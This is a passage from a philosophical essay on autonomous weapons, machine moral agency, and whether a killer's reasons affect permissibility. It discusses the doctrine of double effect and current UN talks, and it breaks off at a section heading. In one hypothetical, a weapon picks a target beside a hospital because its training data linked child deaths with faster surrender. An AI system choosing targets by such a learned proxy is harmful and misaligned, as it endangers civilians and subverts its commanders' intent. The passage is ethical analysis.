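Suppose the munition instead kills a farmer carrying a drainpipe. On the usual view, someone violates a person's right only by breaking a duty to her, and a machine has no duties, so the munition can't have violated the farmer's right. But the captain launched it knowing that the software sometimes makes mistakes, so the farmer's death seems to be more than bad luck, unlike a death caused by a railway trolley that the wind set rolling. If the risk was unreasonable, the captain wronged the farmer. If it was reasonable, the farmer's death is like one from a justified artillery strike, and her family may still deserve compensation.

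Some philosophers wonder whether leaving a harmful decision to an algorithm is a distinct way of acting, neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. One reason is a puzzle based on the footbridge case, in which most people think it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five. If this is wrong partly because of the pusher's attitude to the man, a robot with no attitudes might seem to do nothing wrong by pushing him. We could then make a wrong act permissible by having a machine do it.

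Robillard's view gives a simple answer when someone puts a robot on the bridge to push people off it. She is using them just as she would if she pushed them with a pole. The answer is less simple if she told the robot only to save as many lives as possible and never imagined that it would push anyone. She may have been careless, but she didn't intend to use the person it pushed. A new category might be useful here, although "careless" already describes much of what she did wrong.

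Another objection to leaving such decisions to algorithms is that we may owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions only to those who can want to get them right. We wouldn't make a psychopath a judge, even if we expected his sentences to be correct. This objection has little force when the captain sends a munition over an almost empty wood for five minutes, because she has left it hardly anything to judge. It is much stronger if she sends it over a city and relies on it to determine who is still fighting.

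### What official texts ask for

The current version of US Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to judge each target separately, so the captain's decision at two o'clock could be enough if that level of judgment is appropriate. But people can easily disagree about what counts as appropriate.

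The ICRC wants states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). It seeks a ban on weapons that target humans directly. In a working paper for the final session of the UN experts, the ICRC (2026) also recommended restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, and not, for example, a house that soldiers are using. These rules would prohibit the captain's munition no matter how carefully she used it.

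The ICRC's proposed rules would allow a commander to send an autonomous weapon after tanks, although the crews might die without anyone having judged them individually. If somebody should judge each person who dies, it is hard to see why getting into a tank removes that protection. The ICRC could answer that there is usually less to judge about a tank's crew, since few people in tanks on a battlefield are civilians. That makes the rule sensible, but it also suggests that a general judgment about a type of target can sometimes be good enough.

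The UN experts' draft of December 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW GGE on LAWS). During the 2026 talks, a few participants wanted stronger wording to emphasise that human judgment and control must always be retained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told the preparatory committee (UN 2026). Türkiye put on record its narrow interpretation that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use (United Nations transcript), which would mean that the captain needn't be watching at 2:40.

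The treaty's review conference agreed to a two-year extension in November, but this didn't settle the matter. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, as Anews reports, but any state can block it because the convention works by consensus.

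## The view that machines could become moral agents

The captain's munition couldn't wonder, as a sergeant could, why the deserter in the wood was crying. Armies could keep such weapons out of woods that may contain deserters, or they could try to build a machine that does what the sergeant does. If a machine understood why it should spare the man and held its fire for that reason, it would meet the right-reasons requirement itself, and it would matter much less how little the captain knew when she launched it.

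Some people find the idea of a machine as a moral agent absurd, because they think a machine is the wrong sort of thing to have ethics. Moor (2006), in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, mentions the quick reply that human beings are machines and have ethics. But a weapon may still differ from us in whatever way matters, so it helps to ask how much of a moral agent a given machine is, and Moor distinguishes four grades of moral agency.

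### Four grades of ethical machine

An ethical-impact agent helps or harms people, though nothing in its design concerns ethics. A mine-clearing robot is one because it lets farmers return to their fields. An implicit ethical agent also has no ethics in its software, but its designers built it to avoid harm. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an aircraft's autopilot. A military example is a mine that deactivates after thirty days, which protects children who use the path a year later, even though the mine has no information about them.

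An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to decide what to do. Before firing on the truck at the gun position, it would represent that the men in the back are wounded, that wounded men should be left alone, and that the gunsight beside them may soon be used to shell a town. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). So far only people meet this standard. A machine that met it might refuse an order to attack the truck, tell the officer why the order was wrong, and be troubled if she sent another weapon instead.

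Armies already have robots that clear mines and mines that expire, but the dispute is about whether an explicit ethical agent could judge morally or only a full one could. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Philosophy Now), Moor calls it an "intriguing possibility" that a machine could one day understand ethics. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that anything less than a full ethical agent isn't an agent at all. If so, even a weapon that is an explicit ethical agent decides nothing, and any moral judgment in its attacks must come from people.

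Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen rate machines on two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. A program that warns a targeting officer about a nearby hospital, but controls no weapon, has some sensitivity and almost no autonomy. The captain's munition has some autonomy and almost no sensitivity. This distinction is useful for describing the danger, because a weapon that gains autonomy faster than sensitivity becomes worse even if each new version is more advanced. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) also treats machine moral agency as a matter of degree.

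Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defend what they call "mind-less morality". As Tolmeijer and colleagues report it, they hold that an agent is morally accountable for something good or bad if it is the source of it, but morally responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. The munition that killed the farmer with the drainpipe could therefore be accountable for his death, much as a guard dog is accountable for mauling a visitor, and we could withdraw or retrain either without deciding whether it has a mind. This is a sensible way to talk about machines, but it doesn't answer the right-reasons objection, which concerns the intentional states that lead an agent to kill. Floridi and Sanders require such states for responsibility but not for accountability.

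### Whether playing the right role is enough

Functionalists think a machine could have beliefs and desires. They hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of what causes it, what other states it leads to and what behaviour it produces. On this view, a weapon would take a man's wound as a reason to hold fire if it detected the wound, held fire because of it, would otherwise have fired, and corrected its mistakes in such cases.

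The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes how the correction might work. Any robot working among people will make mistakes, and people learn from theirs partly because others blame them and they feel guilty. The essay proposes a mechanical counterpart called "machine guilt", which doesn't require the robot to feel anything. The robot represents that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and this causes it to revise how it evaluates similar acts. If an officer tells the munition that killing the farmer was a grave mistake, it might wait next time to see whether a man with a tube also has shells.

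The essay compares this with chess. A program that learns to play well becomes sensitive to the safety of its king, and that sensitivity guides its moves. A weapon could similarly become sensitive to injury and surrender, but only within the tasks it was built for. It might recognize when to spare a soldier without recognizing that it is wrong to read a friend's diary.

Correcting errors can't be enough, however. A spam filter changes when its user marks a message as junk, but few people think it feels even a mechanical kind of guilt. Error correction also doesn't remove Sparks's worry that a system trained on people's verdicts can't tell when those people are wrong. Functionalists can reply that the weapon's states must play a role that also lets it reject criticism when it has good reason to. Such a weapon would be harder to build, but this reply doesn't require it to be conscious.

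A critic might still say that the weapon's reasons aren't its own. Charisi and colleagues point out that a person can have a personal motivation to behave ethically, while a machine's motivation comes from its designers, users and regulators. But a child's concern for others also comes partly from her parents, and we consider it her own once she has grown up.

### Consciousness, interests and death

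Others think no arrangement of roles is enough without consciousness. *Non conscious on conscious violence* allows that machines might value and respect human life, but not in the way a conscious being can. On this view, we find autonomous weapons abhorrent because something without consciousness decides to kill someone who has it.

In *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, Zárdai (2023) argues that a morally responsible agent must be able to feel, be vulnerable and know that it has something to lose by ceasing to exist. In one of his examples, an American patrol in Afghanistan was approaching a house known to have sheltered Taliban fighters, and the people there sent out a girl to mind the animals and see where the soldiers were. Zárdai says the soldiers could have regarded her as a combatant, but they didn't shoot. He thinks they more likely felt compassion than followed an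 absolute ban on killing children, because armies do kill children in such situations.

That is plausible, but it shows at most how these soldiers came to spare her. Someone who felt nothing could have spared her because she was a child and adults had sent her. People born unable to feel physical pain can still know that burning someone is wrong and refrain for that reason.

The requirement that a moral agent understand its own death also seems too strong. A woman who knew she could not die, but who had lived among ordinary people for centuries and buried many of them, could surely see that the man on the hillside had a great deal to lose. But she would be conscious and have projects that could fail, so the example doesn't show that something with no interests could understand this. Skerker and colleagues hold that only beings with interests can have duties, and they could accept the example's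 point about death without giving up that view.

### A weapon that never makes a moral mistake

Suppose an explicit ethical agent patrols the wood and the valley for a year. It spares the deserter, the farmer and the men rescuing the wounded, and kills only people whom a conscientious soldier would have killed. Whenever an officer asks why it fired or held fire, it cites sensible considerations, and engineers confirm that these determined what it did. Whether any current model could do this is a separate question.

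A functionalist has to say that the weapon acted for the right reasons. The objection then doesn't apply, so the lives the weapon saves don't have to outweigh it. The functionalist must also think better of the Sociopathic Soldier. If the soldier reliably notices what matters morally, lets it guide him and corrects his mistakes, he too acts for the right reasons, however little he feels. Many people will find that hard to accept.

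Those who think moral agency requires consciousness have to say that all of the weapon's killings were morally defective, even though nothing it did would ever reveal the defect. Suppose doctors discovered that, because of a rare condition, the sergeant had never been conscious. It is hard to see why this would have been a reason to send someone else into the wood, since the people he killed and the people he spared would have fared the same if he had been conscious. If it would have been a reason, we need to know how strong it was and whether it could justify even one additional civilian death.

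In practice, the engineers' check is very important to both sides. Zárdai warns that outward behaviour alone can't assure us that a system that works differently from us will keep behaving as a responsible agent would. A functionalist should be just as worried, because an internal state that tracks fighters' boots doesn't play the role of a reason to spare the innocent.

### Training a virtuous weapon

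The philosopher Don Howard proposes training weapons in good habits. He begins with a design by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, which blocks a weapon from firing unless doing so would comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement programmed into it. Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* claims that such a drone would not on its own have fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, which American forces attacked in 2015, because its rules would typically have included the coordinates of hospitals. But Howard accepts that nobody can write a rule for every contingency, so he wants to add neural networks that acquire habits of moral response, much as children do when we raise them.

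Arkin objects that such a network couldn't justify its choices and that its operator couldn't reliably predict them. Howard answers that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that their justifications are after-the-fact rationalisations, so we shouldn't demand more of robots. This comparison is fair for one robot and one soldier. But an army may install the same network in ten thousand weapons, which would all share its faults, while a soldier's bad habit is usually hers alone.

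Another objection is that people don't agree on which morality to teach. Howard welcomes moral diversity among robots, and expects Saudi and European health-care robots to have different habits about viewing unveiled bodies. For weapons, he thinks widely accepted international law provides enough agreement. He would build on Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, which requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Developers would show in realistic tests that their weapon can do what its task requires. A Brimstone missile attacking vehicles in a set area needs only to tell tanks from passenger cars, while a robot sentry at a checkpoint would need to make much finer distinctions.

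These tests would make armies safer for people living near them, but they would test a weapon's performance rather than its virtue. Aristotle thought that a virtuous person also chooses the right act for its own sake, and a weapon could pass every test without doing that. Howard may reply that a weapon needn't meet Aristotle's standard, but then his proposal supports the outcome view more than it answers the right-reasons objection. In practice, a weapon that keeps learning at the front may also no longer have the habits that passed the tests.

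### Why a truly autonomous machine might have to be ethical

John Hooker thinks that a machine with enough autonomy would have to be good. He published a version of the argument with Tae Wan Kim. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), he says that behaviour is an action only if we can explain it both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite isn't an action, because it has only causes. Suppose, though, that a household robot leaves the dishes unwashed and explains that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water. If we can routinely deal with the robot like this, Hooker thinks we can rationally regard it as an agent, even if we know its program completely and it feels nothing.

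The reasons must also be coherent. If a reason justifies my act, it justifies the same act for anyone in my position, so by acting on it I adopt a policy for everyone. Suppose I lie just because it is convenient. If everybody did that, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve my purpose. Hooker concludes that my reasoning contradicts itself and so can't explain what I did, which means my lie wasn't a genuine action. He argues that other kinds of wrongdoing fail in similar ways, so all genuine actions are ethical, and a truly autonomous machine is ethical.

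This is hard to believe. A general who has prisoners shot because guarding them ties up a battalion has surely acted, and for a reason we understand. Even if his reason is incoherent in some deep way, people often act on incoherent reasons. And even if we accept Hooker's definition, it gives an army very little assurance. If the army's weapon massacred prisoners, we would learn only afterward that it hadn't been truly autonomous. Hooker himself says that some of these machines will turn out to be "clever scoundrels" and that we need safeguards.

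An army might not want a machine that was a moral agent, even if it worked perfectly. Hooker says we could give it goals, provided they were ethical, so it would presumably refuse to fight for an aggressor. He also thinks we would owe it respect as an agent, whether or not it could feel, so the owner of a household robot may not throw it away because she wants a newer one, or lock it in a closet against its will when she goes on holiday. By the same reasoning, a general would need a very good reason to send a similar robot to be destroyed.

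### When the weapon becomes a soldier

Several philosophers think this leaves armies with a dilemma. A machine that can't make moral judgments shouldn't decide whom to kill, but if it can make them, it may be owed moral consideration, and sending it to war then raises the same questions as sending a soldier.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches the dilemma by considering punishment. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. To hold the machine responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, so it would have to be able to suffer. Its suffering would also have to matter enough that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow says such a machine would be a full "moral person". Using it would defeat the purpose of sending robots to fight so that soldiers are not put at risk, because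 "our machines would have become our soldiers".

*A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves 2016) presents a dilemma about consciousness. Critics plausibly worry that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that moral decisions require. This is less of a worry the more robustly intelligent the robots are, but then we may be creating agents that have moral standing just to make them do our bidding.

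Madock sets out a similar problem, the "utility-permissibility paradox", in four premises:

1. Deploying an autonomous weapon is permissible only if we can hold the weapon responsible.
2. Being responsible involves being capable of human-level moral reasoning.
3. Anything capable of such reasoning deserves full moral consideration.
4. An autonomous weapon is useful because it can do complex tasks without being owed full moral consideration.

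Madock takes the first premise from Sparrow and says that the four can't all be true. They can, and they imply only that no weapon is both permissible and useful in the way the fourth describes. Madock adds that deploying a weapon with the moral worth of a human being would be "utterly pointless", but armies find soldiers useful even though they owe them full consideration. A machine owed the same consideration might still be faster or more accurate.

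The dilemma therefore leaves open whether armies could use such machines, but they would have to ask whether the cause is just, whether the risk is necessary and whether the machine agreed to fight. Zárdai thinks the answers would be worse for machines than for people. Most human soldiers had a life before the war and can eventually leave the army, but a machine built only for war has no other life, and he considers it cruel to make one. Designing the machine to want to fight wouldn't help much, because breeding people to long for battle wouldn't amount to getting their consent.

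### Judgment without interests

Only Madock states outright that moral reasoning brings moral status. Sparrow derives that status from suffering, and Jenkins and Purves derive it from consciousness. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, repeats that a genuine agent would have rights or at least interests, but doesn't believe any AI program will ever be one. The dilemma therefore depends on either Madock's third premise or the claim that moral judgment requires something else that brings moral status.

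The third premise is doubtful. If a machine could reason about right and wrong but nothing could ever go well or badly for it, we couldn't hurt it, disappoint it or cut its life short. Hooker would say we must still respect its plans because it is an agent. But it is unclear why frustrating a plan matters if nobody minds. We blame companies for their decisions and expect them to respond, yet a court that dissolves a company doesn't kill anyone. The comparison is imperfect because a company's reasoning takes place in the heads of people, who have interests.

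The Gradient uses this way out of the dilemma. Its robots would feel no pain and have few aims beyond their work, so they would have little or no moral status, but they would still deserve blame for wrongful killings. We could also treat them as we treat people we punish, for example by disabling them to express condemnation, and they would learn from it. The essay argues that if we objected that this didn't hurt them, we should be suspicious of our wish to hurt. People may readily blame such robots. In an experiment the essay describes, a robot called Robovie wrongly denied players a win, and 65% of the players held it accountable to some degree. Because the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, the result also shows that people's readiness to blame a machine is little evidence that it deserves blame.

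An explicit agent without interests would escape the dilemma if functionalists are right about moral judgment. If moral judgment requires consciousness, we would owe the weapon nothing, but it couldn't make moral judgments. Sparrow compares machines like this to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but aren't responsible for what they do.

Functionalists who count a state as guilt because it plays the role of guilt should also count a state that plays the role of pain as pain. Machine guilt makes the weapon avoid repeating what it did, which is part of what pain does for us. The designers would have to build a weapon that corrects itself without suffering. Perhaps this is possible, since The Gradient's essay points out that people can sometimes sense pain without finding it unpleasant. A weapon that adjusted its evaluations after a mistake, without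 entering a state it tried to escape, would be a better candidate than one that learned by trying to make its guilt stop.

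## Whether an agent's reasons affect the permissibility of a killing

Even if no machine can act for a reason, this counts against letting machines kill only if a killer's reasons affect whether the killing, or sending the killer, is permissible. The right-reasons requirement is very hard to defend unless a soldier's hatred can make her otherwise justified shot at the man with the shells wrong. If it can, a machine's lack of reasons might make its shot wrong too.

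Most of the debate is about intentions, meaning what an agent aims at, either as an end or as a means. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, recalls that until about forty years earlier moral philosophers agreed that an agent's intention can make her act impermissible. McMahan still holds this view, but he thinks critics have probably reduced it to a minority position. As an editor of the journal *Ethics*, he reviewed papers that dismissed it in a footnote.

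### The soldier's will

Augustine advised the Roman general Boniface to want peace, and to let necessity rather than his own will kill the enemy. Aquinas allowed soldiers to intend to kill for the common good, but thought they still sinned if private hatred moved them. A weapon has no will and feels no hatred, so it does nothing that either man warned against, but it also can't meet their demands to want peace or kill for the common good. Both were advising people, and it is hard to say what they would have thought of a killer with no will.

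Skerker and colleagues find the same concern with soldiers' reasons in the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. The doctrine covers acts with a foreseeable bad effect, such as a civilian's death, and permits them on four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent does not intend the bad effect as an end.
3. She does not intend it as a means to the good effect.
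4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one, which she cannot avoid.

The doctrine mainly protects civilians. It has little bearing on the man on the hillside, because just war theory lets soldiers intend to kill enemy combatants. The doctrine forbids intending a civilian's death, which a machine that intends nothing can't do. It doesn't require anyone to act for especially good reasons.

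Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972) comes closer to the right-reasons requirement. Madock quotes its claim that "war, conflict, and aggression are relations between persons". A passenger whose taxi driver overcharges her may argue with him about the fare, but she shouldn't mock his accent, which has nothing to do with their quarrel. Nagel thinks that in war, similarly, we may attack an enemy soldier because of the threat he poses, but we may not bomb his family to make him give up.

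Nagel might mean that only certain facts about a person can justify attacking him. A weapon that attacks men carrying shells to a gun can meet that condition, because carrying shells is the sort of fact he has in mind. Or he might mean that the attack must express somebody's attitude to the man. Only this more demanding reading supports the right-reasons requirement, and even then the commander's attitude might be enough.

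### What the pilot asks

In the standard example, two pilots fight on the same side in a just war. Each bombs a military facility next to a children's hospital, destroys both buildings and wins the war. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants the children to die so that their government will surrender in fear, and he bombs the facility only because the explosion will demolish the hospital. According to the doctrine of double effect, the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly, but the terror bomber isn't. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* explains the difference by saying that both pilots cause the deaths but only the terror bomber seeks them.

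Judith Jarvis Thomson asks us to imagine that one of the pilots wants to know beforehand whether he may drop the bombs, and that we can't tell which pilot he is. If intention affects permissibility, we must answer that it depends on what he would intend by dropping them. Thomson finds this absurd. She thinks the pilot should consider the facility, the hospital and the war, not examine his own intentions. In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon gives a similar example in which a commander describes a raid to the prime minister and asks whether it would be permissible. It would be strange for the prime minister to reply that this depends on whether he would intend to kill the civilians or merely foresee their deaths.

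In another of Thomson's examples, a man called Alfred wants his wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is obviously permissible for him to give it to her. Otherwise, morality would require him to let her die because he would be giving her the cure with the intention of killing her.

McMahan replies that believers in double effect never thought people should decide what is permissible by inspecting their own intentions. A conscientious pilot usually doesn't settle on an aim until he knows what he is permitted to do. The terror bomber already has an aim, and may want to know whether it is permissible to drop the bombs for that reason. McMahan answers that it isn't, because frightening the enemy doesn't justify killing children.

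This makes the view less absurd, but it leaves the terror bomber in an awkward position. Suppose he can't bring himself to care about the facility, and his side will lose if nobody bombs it. If he flies home, he avoids acting on a wrongful intention, but his side loses a just war. McMahan can say that the bomber ought to bomb the facility for an acceptable reason. But if he won't, most people on his side would surely still want him to drop the bombs. McMahan accepts something similar about Alfred. Even if the medicine were so expensive that Alfred had no duty to give it up, McMahan thinks we ought to encourage him to give it to his wife in the belief that he is murdering her. So McMahan thinks an agent's intention can make an act impermissible even when other people have good reason to want him to do it.

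### Deciding and criticising

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) argues that the appeal of double effect is an illusion. He explains the illusion by distinguishing two uses of a moral principle. We use a principle deliberatively when we are deciding what to do and ask what counts for and against an act. We use it critically when we assess how someone made a decision and ask whether they gave the right considerations the right weight.

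Suppose a man breaks a promise because doing so will make him money. Afterwards, we may criticise him for treating the money as a good enough reason. But while he was deciding, the reason not to break the promise was that he had made it, and it would have been odd to warn him that he would be acting for the sake of money.

Scanlon thinks people make a similar mistake about terror bombing. An attack that kills civilians can be permissible if it gains a military advantage and the expected deaths aren't excessive, but frightening civilians isn't a military advantage. A raid that could only frighten people is therefore wrong whatever the pilot intends. A raid on a military facility is permissible if the facility's military value justifies it, even if the deaths also frighten the enemy into surrendering. The terror bomber is wrong to think frightening people justifies his raid, but this mistake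 doesn't make the raid impermissible if something else justifies it.

On this account, the hateful soldier's shot was permissible because what the man was doing with the shells justified it. Her hatred is a reason to think badly of her. The same facts justify the weapon's shot, and we can't criticise the weapon for weighing reasons badly if it doesn't weigh them at all.

McMahan doubts that Scanlon can explain everything that double effect explains. He imagines a country that holds regular referendums on its unjust war and surrenders automatically if support falls below a certain level. A pilot ends the war by bombing a district full of civilians who support it, which brings support below that level. The raid terrifies nobody and gains no military advantage. A military advantage is valuable only because it helps to achieve the just cause, so McMahan argues that if civilian deaths are acceptable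 in gaining a military advantage, they should also be acceptable when they achieve the just cause directly. Yet most people would think this raid was plainly wrong.

Scanlon suggests that this might be because, except in cases such as self-defence, the benefits other people would get from someone's death can't justify killing him. He admits that it is hard to formulate this principle so that it gives the right answer in every case. If he succeeds, the principle will also rule out the bombing of the district by an autonomous weapon, and we won't need to find out whether the weapon intended anything.

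### What defenders of intention require

Even if McMahan is right about the two pilots, the right-reasons requirement doesn't follow. He claims only that people must not act for wrongful reasons. Someone who refrains from stealing because she fears prison acts permissibly, though not admirably. Scanlon imagines a woman who hates a man but saves his life to keep his heir, her political opponent, from spending the inheritance on a campaign. McMahan thinks her reason is acceptable too. He says that people who think intention matters need not, and should not, accept that agents must always act for the right reason. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser need something closer to that requirement, because a weapon that acts for no reason doesn't act for a wrongful one.

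According to McMahan, Victor Tadros, another defender of intention, challenges the claim that any reason will do so long as it isn't wrongful, but doesn't commit himself on which intentions make an act impermissible. Tadros also argues that the causal relation between a death and a rescue doesn't matter in itself. Suppose an asteroid knocks a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In a second case, the asteroid instead knocks a large man into the trolley's path, where his body stops it. If it mattered in itself whether a death caused a rescue or was a side effect of it, the first case would be better, but neither seems better than the other. If that is right, and if weapons have no more intentions than asteroids do, distinctions between means and side effects may not apply to what weapons do by themselves.

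Thomas Hurka argues in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) that it is good in itself to care about good things and to hate evils. On his view, it is better if a soldier kills with regret and out of concern for the town than out of hatred, but her motive doesn't determine whether her act is right. Michael Slote holds that an act is right only if it comes from a good motive. Slote's view would be the most useful to Purves and colleagues, but a commander's decision to launch a weapon is also an act, and it may meet his condition because she may have made it from a good motive.

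Hurka's view may support a pro tanto reason for preferring soldiers to machines, though not a strong one. He thinks caring about something is always less valuable than the thing itself. A soldier's concern for a human life is therefore worth less than the life, so it would be hard to justify an additional civilian death by citing one soldier's concern when firing.

Warren Quinn argued that our rights protect us more strongly against harms that people intend than against harms they merely foresee, while Frances Kamm denies that the terror bomber's victims have any right that he act only for the right reason. But if the man on the hillside has lost his right not to be killed, killing him doesn't violate that right, whatever the intention, and neither Quinn's view nor Kamm's gives him a complaint about the weapon.

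### From moral worth to deployment

Purves and his co-authors say their objection fits Julia Markovits's account of moral worth, which requires an agent to act for the reasons that make her act right but doesn't require her to be thinking about morality. If a soldier fires because the shells would otherwise kill people in the town, her shot has moral worth, even if she never asks whether it is permissible. If she fires only because she is afraid of her sergeant, it has none. On this account, a weapon without motivating reasons can't do anything of moral worth.

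But the frightened soldier's shot is just as permissible as the other one. Markovits's account is about why people do what is right, so we have to know what makes an act right before we can apply the account. If acting for the right reasons were part of what made an act right, the account might be circular. It therefore gives us no reason to think that an act without moral worth is wrong.

Purves and colleagues could say that it is wrong to decide to deploy a weapon that can't do anything of moral worth. This needs a further premise, because we constantly rely on things that can't, such as a sea wall, which protects a town but deserves no credit for it. Killing may be different, since the man on the hillside could demand a justification if he had the chance. But the commander could justify the killing to him on the grounds that he was shelling the town.

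If moral worth is what matters, it is also hard to see why she may send the frightened soldier up the hill, since his shot will have no more moral worth than the weapon's. A defender can say that the soldier could at least have acted for the right reason. That is true, but it makes the objection about the weapon's lack of a capacity rather than its killings' lack of moral worth. Skerker and colleagues make an objection of that kind, which depends on their argument about who may receive permission to kill.

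### No reason and a bad reason

McMahan discusses a wartime commander who needs a pilot for a justified bombing raid on the facility beside the hospital. One pilot would do it for the right reason but is incompetent and would probably be shot down. The other is an excellent pilot but a terror bomber. McMahan thinks the second pilot would act impermissibly, but that the commander may still send him because subordinates are responsible for their own intentions.

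The commander has some reasons not to send the pilot. The pilot would stain his moral record, it may be worse for the victims to die wrongfully, and a killing with a wrongful intention may be a worse event than the same killing without one. McMahan thinks these considerations weigh very little. He thinks we should save 100 people from accidental death and one more from a broken leg rather than save 100 others from murder, provided that the murderers won't kill again.

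All three considerations depend on the pilot's wrongful intention, so none applies to a machine without intentions. And if the wrongfulness of 100 murders matters less than a broken leg, the absence of reasons in 100 justified killings can hardly matter more. McMahan's comparison may not extend to a commander who launches a weapon, because he compares wrongs that other people commit, while the commander makes the attack herself. In that case, we should examine her own reasons, which may be excellent.

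Young argues in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably but not certainly act for the right one. On this view, only ideal troops would be preferable to the weapon because of their reasons. The premise that a bad reason is worse than none isn't enough to support this conclusion. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 justified killings, 90 for the right reasons and 10 out of hatred. If each of the 90 is one unit better than a killing by a machine, and each of the 10 is five units worse, the soldiers' killings are better by 40 units in total. The machine's would be better only if each killing out of hatred were more than nine units worse.

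If the right reasons add nothing, though, even one killing out of hatred is enough to favour the machine. Purves and colleagues would have to reject that assumption. They could say that killing for no reason is itself bad, not just less good than killing for the right one. Their Sociopathic Soldier example doesn't show this. The soldier probably has reasons that aren't moral ones, and we may object to his indifference because he is a person who ought to care.

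### The weapon's reasons and the commander's

Two captains could launch identical munitions at the facility beside the hospital, one to destroy the facility and the other to kill the children, and the munitions would do the same thing. McMahan and Thomson would presumably disagree about the captains as they do about the pilots, and neither would need to know whether the munitions had reasons. Young considers the idea that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons for deploying it, but denies that this justifies preferring soldiers, even ideal ones.

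The question is harder when the software makes more of the choices. Suppose a captain lets a weapon attack whichever military facility will end the war soonest. It selects the one beside a hospital because, in its training data, governments surrendered sooner after attacks that killed children. The facility's military value is enough to justify the attack anyway, and no target safer for civilians would do as well. The captain assumes that the weapon selected the facility for its military value.

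A pilot who chose the target on this basis would be a terror bomber. But if the software has no intentions, nobody in this case intends the children's deaths, so double effect doesn't forbid the raid. If functionalists are right and the software does have intentions, McMahan should say that it acts impermissibly. So we would have to settle what counts as a mind before we could say whether the raid was wrong. Scanlon can avoid that question. On his account, the raid is permissible because of the facility's military value, but the captain should stop using the weapon as soon as she learns how it selects targets, because its next target may have children nearby and no military value.

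### Motive and intent in the law of war

The law of war mostly ignores motives, perhaps partly because they are so hard to prove. Intent matters much more. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. The First Additional Protocol prohibits acts of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, such as terror bombing. It also prohibits killing by perfidy, in which a fighter wins an enemy's trust, for example by pretending to surrender, while intending to betray it.

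These rules forbid certain aims, as the doctrine of double effect does. A weapon without intentions can't have a forbidden aim, so a court would have to examine the aims of the people who designed or used it.

Perfidy resembles one of the cases in which Scanlon agrees that intentions matter. A man tells a friend his troubles, and the friend listens only because he plans to put them in a comic novel. The friend wrongs him by letting him continue on a false assumption. Similarly, a soldier who comes forward to accept a false surrender relies on his enemy's intentions. But the man carrying shells up the hillside isn't relying on anyone to shoot him for a good reason, so a machine that shoots him doesn't betray his trust.

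### What would settle the matter

The dispute about the two pilots depends partly on what kind of evidence we accept. McMahan admits that if he were designing morality from scratch, it might not occur to him to make intention relevant. He accepts that intention is relevant because this gives a simple explanation of many firm beliefs, including the belief that terrorism is worse than a justified raid that kills as many people. Scanlon says that nobody has given a satisfying theoretical explanation of why intention should make a difference. Moschella replies that critics misunderstand double effect when they isolate it from the broader moral theory it belongs to. Markoc rejects several of the usual arguments against the relevance of intention, including that it is odd to consider one's intentions when deciding what to do. He thinks the best evidence against the relevance of intention is that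 every attempt to justify it, by cases, principles or theory, has failed.

A better theory of intention could therefore vindicate McMahan, but it wouldn't be enough to support Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument. They need a justified killing that is still wrong, or at least worse, because the thing that carried it out had no reasons, even though the deployer acted for the right reasons and nobody ran an additional risk. Someone who objects to the weapon on the hillside must explain what is wrong without appealing to hatred, danger or contempt, and must say why the commander's reasons weren't enough. Double effect doesn't provide that explanation, because it forbids bad intentions and the weapon has none.

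## What rules of engagement show about codifying combat ethics

Whether or not a killer's reasons matter, a weapon should kill only people whom it is permissible to kill. Followers of McDowell and Dancy doubt that anyone can write down how to do this. Armies have to write rules anyway, because they send frightened young soldiers to places where no officer can advise them. If anyone has codified the ethics of combat, we should expect to find it in armies' rules of engagement.

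### Who writes the rules

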